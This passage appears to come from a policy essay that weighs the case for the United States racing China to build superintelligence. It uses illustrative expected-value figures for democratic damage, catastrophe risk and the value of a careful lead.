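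This is a better defense of racing than the claim that American institutions are safe, because it still holds if they are not. It requires only that a damaged democracy be preferable to a one-party state, as it clearly is for most people who care about political freedom.

But the argument depends on democracy being damaged, not destroyed. Personal rule by whoever controlled a superintelligence might be no better than a Chinese victory. If half of all failures led to such rule, worth 0.1, and the other half to weakened democracies, worth 0.7, b would average 0.4. Holding back would then be worth 0.51 and racing 0.50, a difference too small to favor either choice when the numbers are invented.

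A weakened democracy is the more likely kind of failure if AI arrives gradually. But the most urgent argument for racing depends on AI advancing suddenly. Someone who expects superintelligence to overwhelm China's armed forces within months can't easily assume that American courts would have years to adapt.

Democracy also becomes harder to recover once AI does the work that now makes a government depend on its people. That is a reason to want strong institutions before AGI arrives, which is hard to reconcile with racing to build it.

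The comparison with China is a better argument for staying ahead than for going as fast as possible. Suppose the United States already had a comfortable lead and, at a careful pace, a 70% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe. In the original model, the careful pace would be worth 0.616. Racing, even without harming democracy, would be worth slightly less, 0.612, if it raised the chance of winning only to 75% and the risk of catastrophe to 10%.

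A careful pace helps only if the leader uses the extra time well. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to spend part of its lead on safety, but Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The same doubt applies to democratic safeguards. A president might use a two-year lead to write laws on the use of AI at home, or only to build more powerful systems.
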